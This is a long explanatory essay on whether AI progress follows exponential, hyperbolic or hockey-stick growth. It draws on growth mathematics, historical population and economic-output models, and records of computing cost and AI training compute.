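# Hyperbolic and hockey-stick growth in AI: is the field at the start of a new curve?

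## What is claimed when AI progress is called hyperbolic or a hockey stick?

A quantity grows hyperbolically when its percentage growth rate rises so strongly with its size that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. "Hockey stick" is a looser term for a graph that stays almost flat for a long time and then turns steeply upward. Commentators who apply these terms to artificial intelligence (AI) mean that, after decades of slow progress, the field is now advancing much faster, perhaps at a pace that keeps rising.

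*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, estimates that the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, through cheaper hardware and larger budgets. It estimates that better algorithms contribute a further factor of about three a year. Multiplying the two gives roughly tenfold annual growth in what the report calls effective compute, a figure it rounds down and describes as conservative. But growth by a constant factor every year, however large, is ordinary exponential growth. People who announce a new curve are claiming something more, and they mean at least three different things. Some mean a trend break, in which growth is still exponential but at a lasting higher rate. Others mean that a new technology has started its own S-curve on top of an older one that is levelling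 off. The boldest claim is that AI now speeds up its own development, and that this feedback makes growth hyperbolic.

People use the word "singularity" loosely, which makes these claims harder to tell apart. On a podcast on 25 July 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now, like, in the singularity", a statement that Riemer and Peter (2026) reject in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. Fortune (2026) noted that remarks like this had revived interest in a word once found mainly in science fiction. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula goes to infinity, and only hyperbolic growth and its close relatives have one. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature on technology, from plain accelerating change to a horizon beyond which prediction fails. Genewein and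 colleagues concede that people now use the word for any rapid take-off of AI, infinite or not.

### Why an exponential has no knee

An exponential grows at a constant percentage rate. In symbols, dx/dt = rx, where x is the quantity, t is time and r is the rate. The solution is x(t) = x₀·exp(rt), where x₀ is the starting value. The doubling time is constant at ln 2/r, or about 0.69/r. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every five years reaches 2 at year 5, 4 at year 10 and 64 at year 30.

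On a linear axis, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, that line has a visible bend. Half of the rise from 1 to 64 falls in the last five years. On a square chart the line passes 45 degrees at about year 20, and a viewer would naturally say that growth "took off" around then. If the same square chart is extended to year 60, the line passes 45 degrees at about year 45, and the first thirty years, including the supposed take-off, look flat. The growth rate is the same throughout, so the apparent take-off date depends on how many years the chart covers.

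Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who did much to popularise the singularity, gave a good example of the illusion. In a panel discussion printed in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he said that exponential trends look like nothing at first and explode at the "knee of the curve", and that many areas were then reaching that knee. When he repeated the idea in a book three years later, the blogger amitp (2005) replied that "exponential curves do not have knees". The same post quotes the investor Steve Jurvetson, who had observed that if one plots the curve again five years later, the knee will have moved forward five years too.

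Altman describes this effect accurately in his best-known remark on the subject. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 blog post, he wrote that the arc of exponential progress always looks "vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", though it is one smooth curve. This is true from any point on any exponential, so it is not evidence that 2025 was special. A writer in 1975 could have said the same of computing. The remark also fits awkwardly with the post's opening, where he says the takeoff has already begun.

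A commenter on amitp's post offered a fair defence of the knee, suggesting that it marks the moment when a technology starts to affect most people's daily lives, as the internet did some time in the 1990s after years in which few people outside engineering had heard of it. Such thresholds exist, but they depend on how widely a technology is used and noticed, and a smooth curve can cross one without changing shape. Sandberg formalises a starker case from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence rises along a straight line, a + bt. If observers barely notice differences below the human level, and if the human range is narrow, the machines will seem to stand still for decades and then leap.

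A logarithmic axis removes the illusion because equal distances on it represent equal ratios. The step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 32 to 64, so an exponential becomes a straight line whose slope is its growth rate. Denning (2017), discussing the growth of computing, uses a straight line on log paper to identify exponential growth. A real hockey stick must appear on a logarithmic axis as a change of slope.

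### A steeper line after a break

The trend-break claim, the most modest of the three, is that the growth rate was r₁ up to some date and has been a higher r₂ since then. On the logarithmic axis, this growth appears as two straight segments that meet at a corner, with a fixed doubling time in each segment. The economist Robin Hanson has described the long history of the world economy roughly this way, as a handful of exponential growth modes, each much faster than the one before.

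A corner, where the growth rate changes lastingly, is easily confused with a single jump in level. Suppose a quantity has been doubling every year. If an invention multiplies it by four overnight and the old pace then resumes, it reaches 8 times its earlier level after one year, 16 times after two and 32 times after three. If instead its doubling time falls to six months, with no jump, it reaches 4, 16 and 64 times. The lasting change pulls ahead only in the third year, and it takes longer to detect in real measurements because they scatter. Someone who announces a new growth rate within months of an impressive release may be looking at a jump.

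The trend-break claim does not require the growth rate to rise again. If the claim is right, progress is faster than it used to be, and we can forecast it by extending the new segment in a straight line.

### A new S-curve on an old one

Most growth eventually runs into a limit. The usual formula is the logistic equation, dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K), where K is the ceiling. While x is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. The curve rises fastest at half the ceiling, its inflection point, and then flattens towards K.

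The early part of a logistic curve gives almost no sign that growth will level off. If a logistic starts at 1 with a ceiling of 100, then by the time it reaches 10, an exponential with the same start and the same r would be at 11, a gap that most measures of AI ability could not detect. At the inflection point, the logistic is at 50 and the exponential is at 99. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis used this against Kurzweil, arguing that if the knee is really where an S-curve begins to diverge from its exponential, only about a factor of ten of further growth remains. The arithmetic is sound, but the argument depends on there being an S-curve and on the knee marking that point on it, which Kurzweil would deny.

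A single logistic curve can only bend downward on a logarithmic axis, so an upward bend requires a second logistic. In a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil described technology as a "cascade of S-curves". Computing went from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Each approach eventually reached its limits, and the pressure to replace it grew as those limits became apparent. On Kurzweil's account, the transitions are smooth enough for the overall trend to stay exponential. Modis (2011) accepts the cascade but argues that periods of slow growth separate one curve from the next. Smooth transitions would mean that new technologies continue the existing overall curve rather than start a new one. If growth slows between curves, each transition would produce a small hockey stick, flat and then steep, but this would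 not show whether the growth rate had permanently increased.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) applies the idea to language models. It splits a model's ability into a base part, which comes from size and training data, and a reasoning part, which comes from training models to work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI's o1 brought this kind of training to prominence in late 2024. The paper's formula multiplies the two parts: ability = γ₁·b·(1 + γ₂·r), where b (base) and r (reasoning, no longer a growth rate) are each S-curves in the model's release date and the two γ's are weights. The product can keep looking exponential for some time after the base flattens, because reasoning is still climbing.

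They also prove a more general result for a product of many S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product's percentage growth rate is highest at the start, when all the curves are growing together. As each curve passes its inflection point, the product loses that curve's share of the growth rate, until the last curve flattens and growth stops. A pure product of S-curves therefore never steepens on a logarithmic axis, though it slows more gradually than a single S-curve. The "1 +" in the formula for language models allows an upward turn because reasoning adds almost nothing at first and a great deal later.

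Ge and colleagues present this as a plausible alternative to exponential growth and say it is not a rigorous forecast. The line continues as long as breakthroughs keep arriving and levels off if they stop, but the formula does not predict when the next one will come.

### Feedback and the hyperbola

The percentage growth rate could instead rise with the level of the technology, x, because better AI systems help to build their successors. The simplest formula for this is dx/dt = k·x^(1+ε), with ε above zero. Dividing by x gives the percentage rate, k·x^ε, which rises with x. If ε is zero, growth is exponential.

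To see where the infinity comes from, add up the time that each stretch of the climb takes. Getting from x₀ to some higher level X takes (x₀^(−ε) − X^(−ε))/(εk). As X grows without limit, the second term shrinks to nothing, and the total time stays finite:

t* = 1/(ε·k·x₀^ε)

If ε = 1, x₀ = 1 and k = 0.1 a year, then t* is 10 years. The quantity doubles in the first five years, again in the next two and a half, then in one and a quarter, and so on. These intervals add up to ten years. The table compares this growth with an exponential that doubles every five years.

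| Year | Fixed doubling time of five years | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 8.75 | 3.36 | 8 |
| 10 | 4 | diverges |

For the first half of the decade, the hyperbola is slightly behind the exponential, and a ten per cent measurement error would hide the difference. Nearly all of its growth comes at the end. Weak feedback is even harder to detect. With ε = 0.1 and the other numbers unchanged, the first doubling takes 6.7 years, and the doubling time halves only after the quantity has grown a thousandfold, which takes fifty years. That curve also reaches infinity, at year 100, but a straight line on a log plot would fit it well for decades.

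A shrinking doubling time does not by itself mean that growth is hyperbolic. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would follow exp(0.05t²), which eventually exceeds every exponential but is finite on every date. The solution to dx/dt = x·log x, an exponential inside an exponential, also has no singularity. Whether a singularity occurs depends on how growth responds to x at every size, however large. Ord therefore argues that measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor exclude a singularity without first assuming a formula.

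Altman also makes the feedback claim, in the same post where he describes progress as a smooth exponential. He calls the use of AI tools in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and expects the rate of progress to keep accelerating. If he means that the percentage growth rate will rise, the curve is not exponential. It would bend upward on a log scale and would no longer look the same from every point along it.

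### What an infinity in the formula can mean

The number of chips, researchers or calculations per second will never be infinite, because each one takes some matter, energy and time to produce, and these are finite. Sandberg lists infinite progress among his nine meanings but adds that few people, if any, find it plausible, and Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects it. The apparent exceptions are ratios. For example, the mean time between a machine's failures becomes infinite if the machine stops failing, but this only means that its reliability has reached 100%.

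A hyperbolic formula reaches infinity at a finite date, but that is not enough reason to reject it, as some economists have done. Newton's law of gravity gives an infinite force between two points at zero distance, and it still predicts the orbits of the planets. Sandberg similarly treats singularities in growth models as signs that some factor outside the model must take over before the date arrives. A hyperbolic fit is worth having if it predicts a substantial stretch of the data better than an exponential or another equally simple curve, and if a known mechanism would explain it.

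In the worked example, if some limit halts growth when x reaches 100, growth stops at year 9.9. If the limit is 1,000, it stops at year 9.99. A good hyperbolic fit therefore helps a lot in estimating when the present regime has to end, but very little in estimating how high growth will have reached by then. The regime may last only a few years and, as Ord points out, still cover an enormous range of capability. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to lower the growth rate well before any singularity, which would turn the hyperbola into the lower part of an S-curve. They say it is unknown where those frictions would set in for automated AI research.

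In one scenario Ord sketches, progress starts as an exponential at the pace of human research. Automation then shortens each round of improvement, so the growth rate climbs for a while. Because experiments and training runs take some minimum time, the rounds eventually stop getting shorter, and growth settles into a second, much faster exponential before it saturates. A hyperbola could fit the data from the climb reasonably well. Plotted later on a logarithmic axis, the same history would show a trend break with a rounded corner, followed by a plateau.

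## Has anything grown hyperbolically before?

The best-known candidate is world population. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They fitted a hyperbola to world population and calculated the day on which the population would become infinite.

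Animals in a confined space compete, so their growth slows as their numbers rise, which gives a logistic curve. The three authors supposed that people might behave differently because they can communicate. A larger population could form a stronger coalition against nature, and its percentage growth rate would then rise with its size. They collected 24 published estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained this fit:

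N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population doubles each time the number of remaining years halves. The curve differed from the population estimates by about 7 per cent on average, and the authors put the uncertainty in the end date at five and a half years either way. They also claimed that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years using the population figures of his day, and Charlemagne to within 300. Roodman (2020) remarks in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that the choice of a Friday the 13th suggests they were partly joking.

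For three decades, the formula closely fit data its authors had not seen. The table gives population in billions, at mid-year except in the last row.

| Date | 1960 formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| Early October 2026 | about 1,700 | about 8.3 |

Five weeks before doomsday, the formula is too high by a factor of about 200. Population growth began to slow long before the total fell behind. It peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since halved. The formula implied only about 1.7 per cent at the time of the peak, so the population built up a lead that took decades to disappear. By the mid-1980s the formula implied 2.4 per cent, but actual growth was 1.8 per cent. The total was still ahead in 1987, when Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule",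 and in 1994, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* The online essay *End of the world in 2026?* dates the divergence of the two curves to around 2000, some thirty years after the growth rate peaked.

### More people, more ideas

The 1960 paper had a good fit and only a sketch of a mechanism. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a fuller one. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the fact that an invention costs the same however many people go on to use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. The growth rate of technology, A, is then proportional to population, P:

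(dA/dt)/A = g·P

where g is research productivity per person. The other half of the model comes from Malthus. Whenever better technology lifts income above a subsistence level, population grows until income has fallen back to it. Population therefore keeps pace with technology, and its own growth rate becomes proportional to its size:

(dP/dt)/P = g·P/(1 − α)

where α measures how strongly output responds to extra labour. This is the simple hyperbola, with ε = 1 in the notation of the previous section.

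Kremer tested whether larger populations grow faster, using population estimates going back a million years. Across 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth a year. Population size accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates, or 62 per cent once he weighted the periods for their very unequal lengths. Average growth also rose as the population did, from 0.037 per cent a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, to 0.073 per cent from then until 1600, and to 2 per cent in the 1960s.

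Two quantities can rise together for unrelated reasons, so Kremer compared regions that had different populations and could not exchange ideas. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have been more advanced when contact resumed around 1500, and they were. The Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, compared with 0.36 in the Americas, which had cities and calendars, and 0.026 in Australia, whose people hunted and gathered. The Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the probability of this order would be 1 in 24 for the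 four regions still inhabited and 1 in 120 for all five.

Those odds address only luck. A bigger land mass also has more wild plants and animals worth domesticating, which could produce the same ranking. The model also fits the quantities less well than the order. When Kremer set it to reproduce the Old World's density, it gave the Americas about 0.06 people per square kilometre, a sixth of the actual figure. Tasmania was in fact about as densely settled as the much larger Australian mainland. Later evidence on the link between population and technology is mixed. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* found simpler tools on islands with fewer people, but notes that two earlier systematic tests, on continental populations, had found no such pattern.

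Kremer was writing after the population growth rate had begun to fall, and he extended his model to explain why. In his account, population takes time to catch up with technology. The delay hardly matters when technology advances slowly, but as it speeds up, income rises above subsistence. At higher incomes people have fewer children, so the acceleration could end without the world running out of food or room.

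### From people to output

A society that has fewer children as it gets richer can still spend its wealth on research, so the feedback might continue in economic output after it has stopped in population. According to *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), output grew roughly as the square of population until the early 1970s, because the surplus each person produced was also rising.

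David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $74 trillion in 2019. He used a small example to show why growth might accelerate. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, investment adds one unit to each stock, doubling all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so it adds four units to each stock, raising each from 2 to 6. Output then grows ninefold, to 36. Standard growth models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a constant rate for reasons outside the economy.

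A smooth curve can't account for shocks like the Black Death, so Roodman built a stochastic model in which growth tends to rise with the size of the economy, random shocks push it up or down, and each shock affects all later growth. He fitted the model to the historical record and simulated 10,000 histories. The real one stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. In simulations starting from 2019, the median path reached infinity in 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either side, and the chance of never reaching it was about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That probability assumes the model's form is right, so it is not evidence for that form.

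Roodman then tested each stretch of history against a version of the model fitted only to earlier data. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions, and the next two observations, for 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th. Industrialisation was more abrupt than the model's random shocks could easily explain. The four observations since 1990 were all at low percentiles, which means growth in recent decades has been slower and steadier than the earlier record would suggest.

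Growth since then has not supported Roodman's model. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague of his, the model gives even odds of 30 per cent annual growth by 2043. A smooth hyperbola with Roodman's exponent, ending in 2047, would have the world economy growing by 8 to 9 per cent in 2026. The International Monetary Fund projects 3.1 per cent, as reported in Our World in Data's *How fast is the global economy growing*. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, keeps the median date of 2047, but presents it as an outside view to weigh against the usual expectation that growth will settle at 2.5 per cent or less. He takes the infinity as a hint that the world economy is less stable than textbook models imply. In one of his simulations, production can use up natural resources, and explosive growth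 turns into collapse.

### One acceleration or several jumps?

The main alternative to a single hyperbola is Robin Hanson's sequence of exponential growth modes. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fitted world output over two million years with three modes, called hunting, farming and industry. Its formula lets one mode take over gradually from another. Output doubled roughly every 900 years under farming and about every 15 years in the twentieth century. Growth is steady within each mode, but Hanson (2000) estimated that each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the last, so the economy might double within days in a fourth mode.

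Recent growth has also been slower than this model predicts. In Hanson's essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, the fit implies that the transition to industry is unfinished and that the doubling time will fall to about six years. At 3.1 per cent annual growth, it is about 22 years. The AI researcher Paul Christiano's post *Hyperbolic growth* lists successive doubling times of world output since the year 0: 1,000 years, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15, the last ending in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one under way when he wrote had already lasted longer.

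Garfinkel (2020) reviewed the sources in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and concluded that the ancient data cannot distinguish hyperbolic growth from a series of jumps. As far as he could establish, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. The better-grounded archaeological series, which infer population from radiocarbon dates, are slightly at odds with steady acceleration. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A single transition would explain it at least as well. When he estimated the exponent ε from population data up to 1700, the plausible range was about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for exponential growth. He added that the data are too poor to confirm his own view either.

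Christiano accepted much of this. A 50% error in the population estimate for the year 1 would erase the apparent speed-up between the ancient and medieval periods, and he thought the real error might well be larger. But he drew a different conclusion. He argued that a model with three separate exponentials ought to fit better than a single accelerating curve because it has more adjustable parameters, yet it fits badly after 1500, where the data are best. And if the ancient figures are guesswork, the popular sense that history moved in distinct revolutions is guesswork too. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would also look like continuous acceleration while it was happening. The period after 1500 also began unusually, because potatoes and maize from the Americas allowed populations elsewhere to surge.

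Roodman objected in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Garfinkel had argued against too narrow a hypothesis. Kremer's model needs ε = 1, but any value above zero leads to infinity, and Roodman's own estimate for world output is about 0.55. He conceded that growth may have accelerated in episodes, as his model's trouble with the nineteenth century suggests. But he doubted that this makes future growth any less explosive, because if each of Hanson's modes is far shorter and faster than the one before, the successive modes converge on a finite date.

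By the end of the exchange, Garfinkel was claiming only that the two stories are comparably plausible. Cold Takes had relied on the accelerating version in its case that this may be the most important century, but even its *A note on historical economic growth* calls the fit "reasonable (though ambiguous)", which seems about right. Population and output grew faster than exponentially between roughly 1500 and the 1960s. The surviving evidence probably cannot settle whether one hyperbola covers the ten thousand years before that.

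### Where the loop broke

This dispute does not concern what happened to population after 1968. In Kremer's loop, more people produced more ideas, more ideas raised output, and more output supported more people. People kept finding new ideas and output kept growing, but higher incomes no longer led families to have more children, and that was enough to end hyperbolic population growth. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains why output growth stopped accelerating too. In the growth models its author finds most plausible, new ideas get harder to find, so even a constant growth rate requires an ever larger population to search for them. Growth in these models can accelerate only if extra output keeps leading to extra people.

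Nobody could have predicted this from the 1960 formula, because its only variable is the number of people, and it combines births, inventions and harvests into one exponent. Its close fit over nineteen centuries showed that the loop as a whole had kept working (if the early figures can be trusted), but not which part of it would fail or when. Birth rates and incomes in rich countries would have been a better guide, since families there were already small. If economic growth does explode again, Roodman thinks AI is the most plausible cause, because economic output could be spent on machines that do research, without waiting for more researchers to be born.

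## Does computing since 1945 show a plateau and then steep growth?

Whether computing since 1945 shows a plateau and then steep growth depends on what one measures. The cost of a calculation began to fall steeply in the 1940s, but the amount of calculation used to train an AI system began growing faster only around 2010. The two changes had different causes, and only the later one coincides with the rise of modern AI. What the public saw of AI did not closely follow either change.

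### The break in the 1940s

The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected speeds and prices for 253 devices, from nineteenth-century calculators to the computers of 2006. His unit of computer power is roughly the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers by hand in seven seconds and multiply two in 80. He rated adding machines by their addition time, because almost all commercial machines before the Second World War could only add. He rated computers built between the war and about 1975 with a formula that combined word length, memory, calculation time and input and output time, and later machines with standard test programs, such as playing chess and simulating car crashes. To find the cost of a computation, he charged 10 per cent interest and 10 per cent depreciation a year on each machine's price, assumed 2,000 hours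 of use, added running costs and corrected for inflation.

Splicing different performance measures into one index could produce a large error over a trillion-fold range. To check for this, a colleague ran 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a Dell personal computer. In this direct test, the machine was 470 billion times as powerful as a person calculating by hand, compared with 410 billion times according to the spliced index.

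Before the Second World War, progress in computing was slow. The manufacturer Burroughs reported in 1909 that a clerk with its adding machine was six times as fast as one without, and the best pre-war machines in Nordhaus's data were 10 to 100 times as fast as hand calculation. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan in four contests out of five. Nordhaus used a statistical test to find the year when progress sped up, and 1944 fit best, though neighbouring years fit almost as well. The table gives his estimates of how fast the cost of computation fell. He measured rates in natural logarithms, so 69 per cent a year means the cost halves every year.

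| Period | Fall in cost (log per cent a year) | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6 | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1 | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5 | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3 | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3 | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8 | 14 months |

The pre-war figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Another of Nordhaus's calculations gives gains of around 3 per cent a year for that period, about the same as for the economy as a whole. So the cost of computation did plateau and then fall steeply, but the turn came some eighty years ago. Costs then fell more and more slowly for three decades and much faster after that, so the rate of decline was neither constant nor steadily rising. Nordhaus left the cause of the slowdown open.

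People often call the whole trend Moore's law, after Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder who observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a given area of chip was doubling every year. Tuomi argues in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that later interpretations went far beyond Moore's original assumptions, which were about chip manufacturing. Nordhaus's data support this objection. Rapid gains in computer performance began two decades before Moore wrote, and from 1982 to 2001 performance grew 18 per cent a year faster than Moore's law implied.

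The pre-war figures are the least reliable part of the record. Nordhaus found data on 32 technologies from before 1940, but considered both price and performance reasonably reliable for only 12 of them. Estimates of the early machines' speeds differ by as much as a factor of three, but errors of that size can't remove the break. A threefold error spread over the ninety years before 1940 changes the growth rate by about one percentage point a year, and the rate jumped by more than forty percentage points.

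Sources disagree more about how flat the plateau was. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimates a thousandfold improvement between 1900 and 1940, or a doubling every four years, and a millionfold improvement between 1940 and 1980, or a doubling every two years. By the late 1990s, he saw performance doubling every 12 months. On these figures, the growth rate kept rising and there was no plateau. Moravec's and Nordhaus's records are not independent, since an earlier version of Nordhaus's study took much of its data from Moravec, according to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*. The two records differ most on the calculators people used before computers.

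### Slower gains since the 2000s

Neither record extends far enough to show what happened next. In the mid-2010s, AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, found that computing power per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter century. Over the latest six to eight years, however, growth had slowed to tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or a doubling every three to five years.

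Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI systems train, have done somewhat better. *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022), written for Epoch AI, an institute that tracks the inputs to AI, covers 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Operations per second per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, or about every two years for GPUs common in AI research. In Nordhaus's units, that is roughly 28 to 33 per cent a year, less than half the rate of 1985–1995. The comparison understates the progress of recent chips a little, because it counts arithmetic at one standard precision, and AI developers have gained a good deal more by switching to less precise numbers.

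So the cost of computation fell faster when personal computers were spreading than it has in the era of modern AI. This doesn't mean that hardware is approaching its limits. Moravec recalls that in the mid-1970s experienced engineers wrote many articles explaining why chips could not shrink much further. The decade in which Nordhaus found the slowest progress began at about that time, and the decade with the fastest progress came immediately after it.

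### A corner or a curve

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested whether computing's long-run growth is exponential. They used six series: information stored per unit of volume, cable bandwidth, calculations per second, and a cost-based version of each. They included only devices that set a new record. Five of the series go back to the nineteenth century.

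They fitted each one with the formula

y(t) = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

where y is performance, t is time, and α, β and λ are numbers that the fit has to find. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, it is the hyperbola dx/dt = k·x^(1+ε) described earlier, with ε = −λ and k = β, and its doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year until it reaches zero. The fit also allowed for the way in which technologies that are ahead of the trend at one moment tend to be ahead of it soon afterwards, which a simple straight-line fit ignores. In all six series λ was negative by a statistically significant amount, so Nagy and colleagues rejected the plain exponential.

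This is weaker evidence for a hyperbola than it may sound. Nagy and colleagues also tried two exponentials joined at a date estimated from the data, and a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. After a penalty for extra parameters, the joined exponentials scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, but the differences were too small to decide between them. The estimated dates at which the hyperbolas would reach infinity were too uncertain to be useful. Nagy and colleagues also warned that a curve fitted to past data may predict badly. They doubted that the joined exponentials would do any better, since a third trend could follow the first two.

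An appendix derives the same formula from assumptions about how long it takes to complete all the separate steps an innovation requires. In this derivation, computers don't help design their successors, so a hyperbolic trend in hardware would not, on its own, be evidence that machines were speeding up their own improvement.

Much of the evidence against the exponential probably comes from before 1945. Slow growth before that date and fast growth after it are enough to rule out a constant growth rate, whatever happened within each period. The post-war data alone look much less hyperbolic. A hyperbola's doubling time can only shrink, but in Nordhaus's figures the time for costs to halve rose from 18 months to more than three years before it fell to 11 months. For GPUs it is back to two years or more. These figures don't all measure exactly the same thing, but a steadily accelerating curve would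 not produce such large reversals.

### Kurzweil's chart

The most famous chart of this record is Kurzweil's plot of calculations per second per $1,000 across the twentieth century. Its vertical axis is logarithmic, so its upward bend means that the growth rate itself increased. Kurzweil interprets the bend as a double exponential. Steve Jurvetson argues in *transcending moores law* (2009) that the Great Depression, the world wars and recessions did not meaningfully change the long-term trend. That claim is hard to reconcile with Nordhaus, who found the sharpest break in two centuries in the middle of the Second World War.

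The chart's main weakness is its selection of machines. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil described the points as 49 famous calculators and computers. His source list, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, includes a magazine article, an account of the US Army's early computers and several online chronologies. Fame isn't a consistent criterion, because one machine may be famous for being the fastest of its day and another for selling well. A different selection could make the line smoother or steeper even if every figure were correct.

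This criticism does little to weaken the post-war part of the chart. Moravec plotted 150 computers, Nordhaus used every device for which he could find a price and a speed, and both found an enormous rise after 1945. The selection of machines matters more for the early decades, where a few calculators determine whether the line slopes upward, as a double exponential requires, or stays nearly flat until the war. People who see corners in the data also have to choose how to divide it into segments, and Jurvetson warned Nagy and colleagues that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments".

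Calculations per $1,000 is also a ratio, so a computer that cost a million dollars appears on the chart at a thousandth of its actual speed, although nobody could buy a thousandth of it. Researchers had to use whole machines, and for a long time the machines that AI researchers used did not get faster.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec claimed that from 1960 to 1990 the power of computers in general rose a hundred thousandfold, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second). In the late 1950s, AI centres had the largest computers of the day, such as the IBM 704, which provided a good fraction of 1 MIPS. In the 1960s they used medium-sized machines of similar speed that cost a few million dollars. For most of the 1970s they relied on the PDP-10, which ran at just under 1 MIPS. The price of 1 MIPS then fell from $100,000 with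 the VAX in the early 1980s to about $10,000 with the Sun-3 workstation a few years later, and to $1,000 with a basic personal computer by 1990.

As hardware improved, AI researchers had, in effect, bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones. Their early programs had disappointed, and support for military-related research fell sharply at the end of the Vietnam War. When money returned in the 1980s, more research groups had to share it. In a reply to commentators published by IEET, the institute behind the journal that ran his article, Moravec named lack of money as the major reason. He added that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, and others had not thought they needed more computing power, and had passed this attitude on to generations of students.

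After 1990, prices could hardly fall any further, and the gains went into speed. The computing power available to individual programs doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Carnegie Mellon's *AI's Sudden Boil*, a later version of the same chart, extends the line to 1,000 MIPS in 2000. On a logarithmic axis, this is a true hockey stick. But the steep part rose no faster than hardware improved in general, which Nordhaus estimated as a doubling every 11 to 14 months in those years. The plateau was the unusual part, and it ended when AI researchers stopped moving to cheaper machines.

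Moravec's evidence is a set of examples, mainly the standard machines of the leading laboratories. Apparently no one has published a systematic survey of AI programs from the period to check the plateau, and the best dataset on a related quantity shows quite a different pattern.

### Training compute bends around 2010

That dataset comes from Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022). *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* estimates the training compute of 123 milestone systems since 1952. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. To qualify, a system had to learn from data, improve on the best existing results and be notable, for example by having more than 1,000 citations.

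| Systems | Number | Doubling time | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 |
| Regular scale, 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 |
| Large scale, late 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 |

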